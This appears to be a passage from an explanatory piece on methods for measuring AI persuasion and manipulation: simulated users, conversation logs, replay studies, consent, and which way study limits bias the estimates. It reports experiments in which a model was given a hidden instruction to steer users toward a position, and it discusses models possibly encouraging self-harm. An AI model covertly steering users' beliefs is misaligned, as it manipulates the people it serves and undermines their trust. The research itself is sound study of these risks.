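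Researchers can use simulated users by having one AI try to persuade another that is playing a person. This harms nobody, but it's useful only if the simulated person changes their mind the way a real one would. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) recorded people's beliefs after every message from an AI persuader, then compared them with simulations. About half of the people tracked this way barely changed their beliefs. The others shifted a lot early on and then went part of the way back.

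A language model simply told to play a person did not behave like this. An AI judge scored its conversations at 64.7 out of 100 for resembling a human's, compared with 80.0 for conversations with real people. The model was also too easily swayed by a naive persuader. The researchers then built a simulator that explicitly tracks several connected beliefs. It splits each message into separate claims, uses each claim as evidence to strengthen or weaken the relevant beliefs, and then writes a reply. The simulator scored 81.3.

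The score shows that the simulator's conversations look human to another AI, which is a weaker result than predicting what a particular person would believe. The simulator was also built for 27 debating topics, such as whether social media are making people stupid. To check whether it works for encouragement of self-harm, researchers would need to compare it with real people whom an AI had encouraged to harm themselves. Simulation would be most valuable for behaviours like this, but nobody can run the experiments needed to check it.

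Records of real conversations can include harms that no ethics board would approve in an experiment, and they are also good for measuring how often something happens. In one week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to an Anthropic analysis that Velez and colleagues cite.

It is much harder to tell from records how a conversation affected someone. Users don't rate their beliefs before and after, and the people who ask an AI about a conspiracy theory differ from those who don't. Researchers also can't work out the effect from the text. When Shen and colleagues applied several automated tests for manipulation to their own transcripts, one score was weakly related to how far people's beliefs had moved, and the rest were essentially unrelated. Language models asked to predict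 the change directly did better, but were still typically off by 14 to 17 points on a 100-point scale.

Using records also raises problems of consent. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who had ethical approval for a paper based on Reddit posts but retracted it after complaints. It also cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of a set of Reddit studies mentioned ethics review. A researcher who finds that an AI gave someone dangerous advice last year may also have no way to tell that person.

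Researchers can make better use of records by replaying them to a model. Velez and colleagues sent their participants' real opening messages to the model with its hidden instruction added, and counted how often it raised basic income. No participant had to see the replies. Researchers could do the same with messages from people in distress, to find out whether a model ever encourages self-harm. This would measure only what the model does, not its effect on people, but a single reply encouraging self-harm is enough to show that something needs fixing.

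### Which way do the limits bias the results?

Each limit makes studies safer and also changes what they find. Some of the likely errors point in a known direction, but several don't.

| Limit | Likely effect on estimates of AI's influence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Paying people to discuss a chosen topic | Too high for everyday use | In ordinary use, the topic seldom comes up |
| Measuring belief instead of action | Too high if read as a change in behaviour | People often believe something without acting on it |
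| Excluding or protecting people in distress | Probably too low for those people | They may be the easiest to influence |
| Warning people in the consent form | Probably too low, by an unknown amount | Some will be more careful than usual |
| Using only mild, low-stakes topics | Unknown | High stakes could make people more careful or more desperate |
| Stopping after one session | Unknown | Repetition could add to the effect, or it could fade |
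| Using invented facts | Unknown | People have less to contradict the claim but also less reason to care |
| Simulating the users | Depends on the simulator | Some models overestimate belief change and others underestimate it |

Shen and colleagues think they may have underestimated manipulation by avoiding high-stakes harms. That could be right for someone desperate for an answer. But a person deciding whether to stop a medicine may also ring a pharmacist, which few people would do about a claim they read in a survey. Without data from real high-stakes decisions, it's hard to say whether the desperation or the checking matters more.

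The effect of short sessions is also uncertain. Murphy and colleagues cite evidence that repetition makes misinformation more potent and that its effects sometimes grow over time. The eight-week experiment found no clear sign that the effect grew, but most participants encountered the argument so rarely that the experiment hardly tested repetition. An AI companion that raised the same idea every night might be much more persuasive.

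Mock posts are another uncertain case. The proportion of people who said they would share a post supporting a conspiracy theory fell by 24 percentage points after they talked to an AI that argued against it. The measure can therefore detect a change, although it showed no clear rise after an AI argued for a theory. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that what people say they would share is a reasonable guide to what they do share. But people may write more cautiously for researchers than for friends who already believe the theory, and the experiment would then miss some of the harm.

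Combining methods to get around these problems, for instance by multiplying the effect of a persuasive conversation by how often such conversations happen, can produce large errors. In the eight-week experiment, the hidden instruction raised the share of people who met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of these additional people had moved as far as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The actual effect was 0.034, less than a fifth of that, because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a conversation. For a companion that people talk to every night, the estimate could instead be too low, but no experiment has yet exposed people to enough of these conversations to find out.
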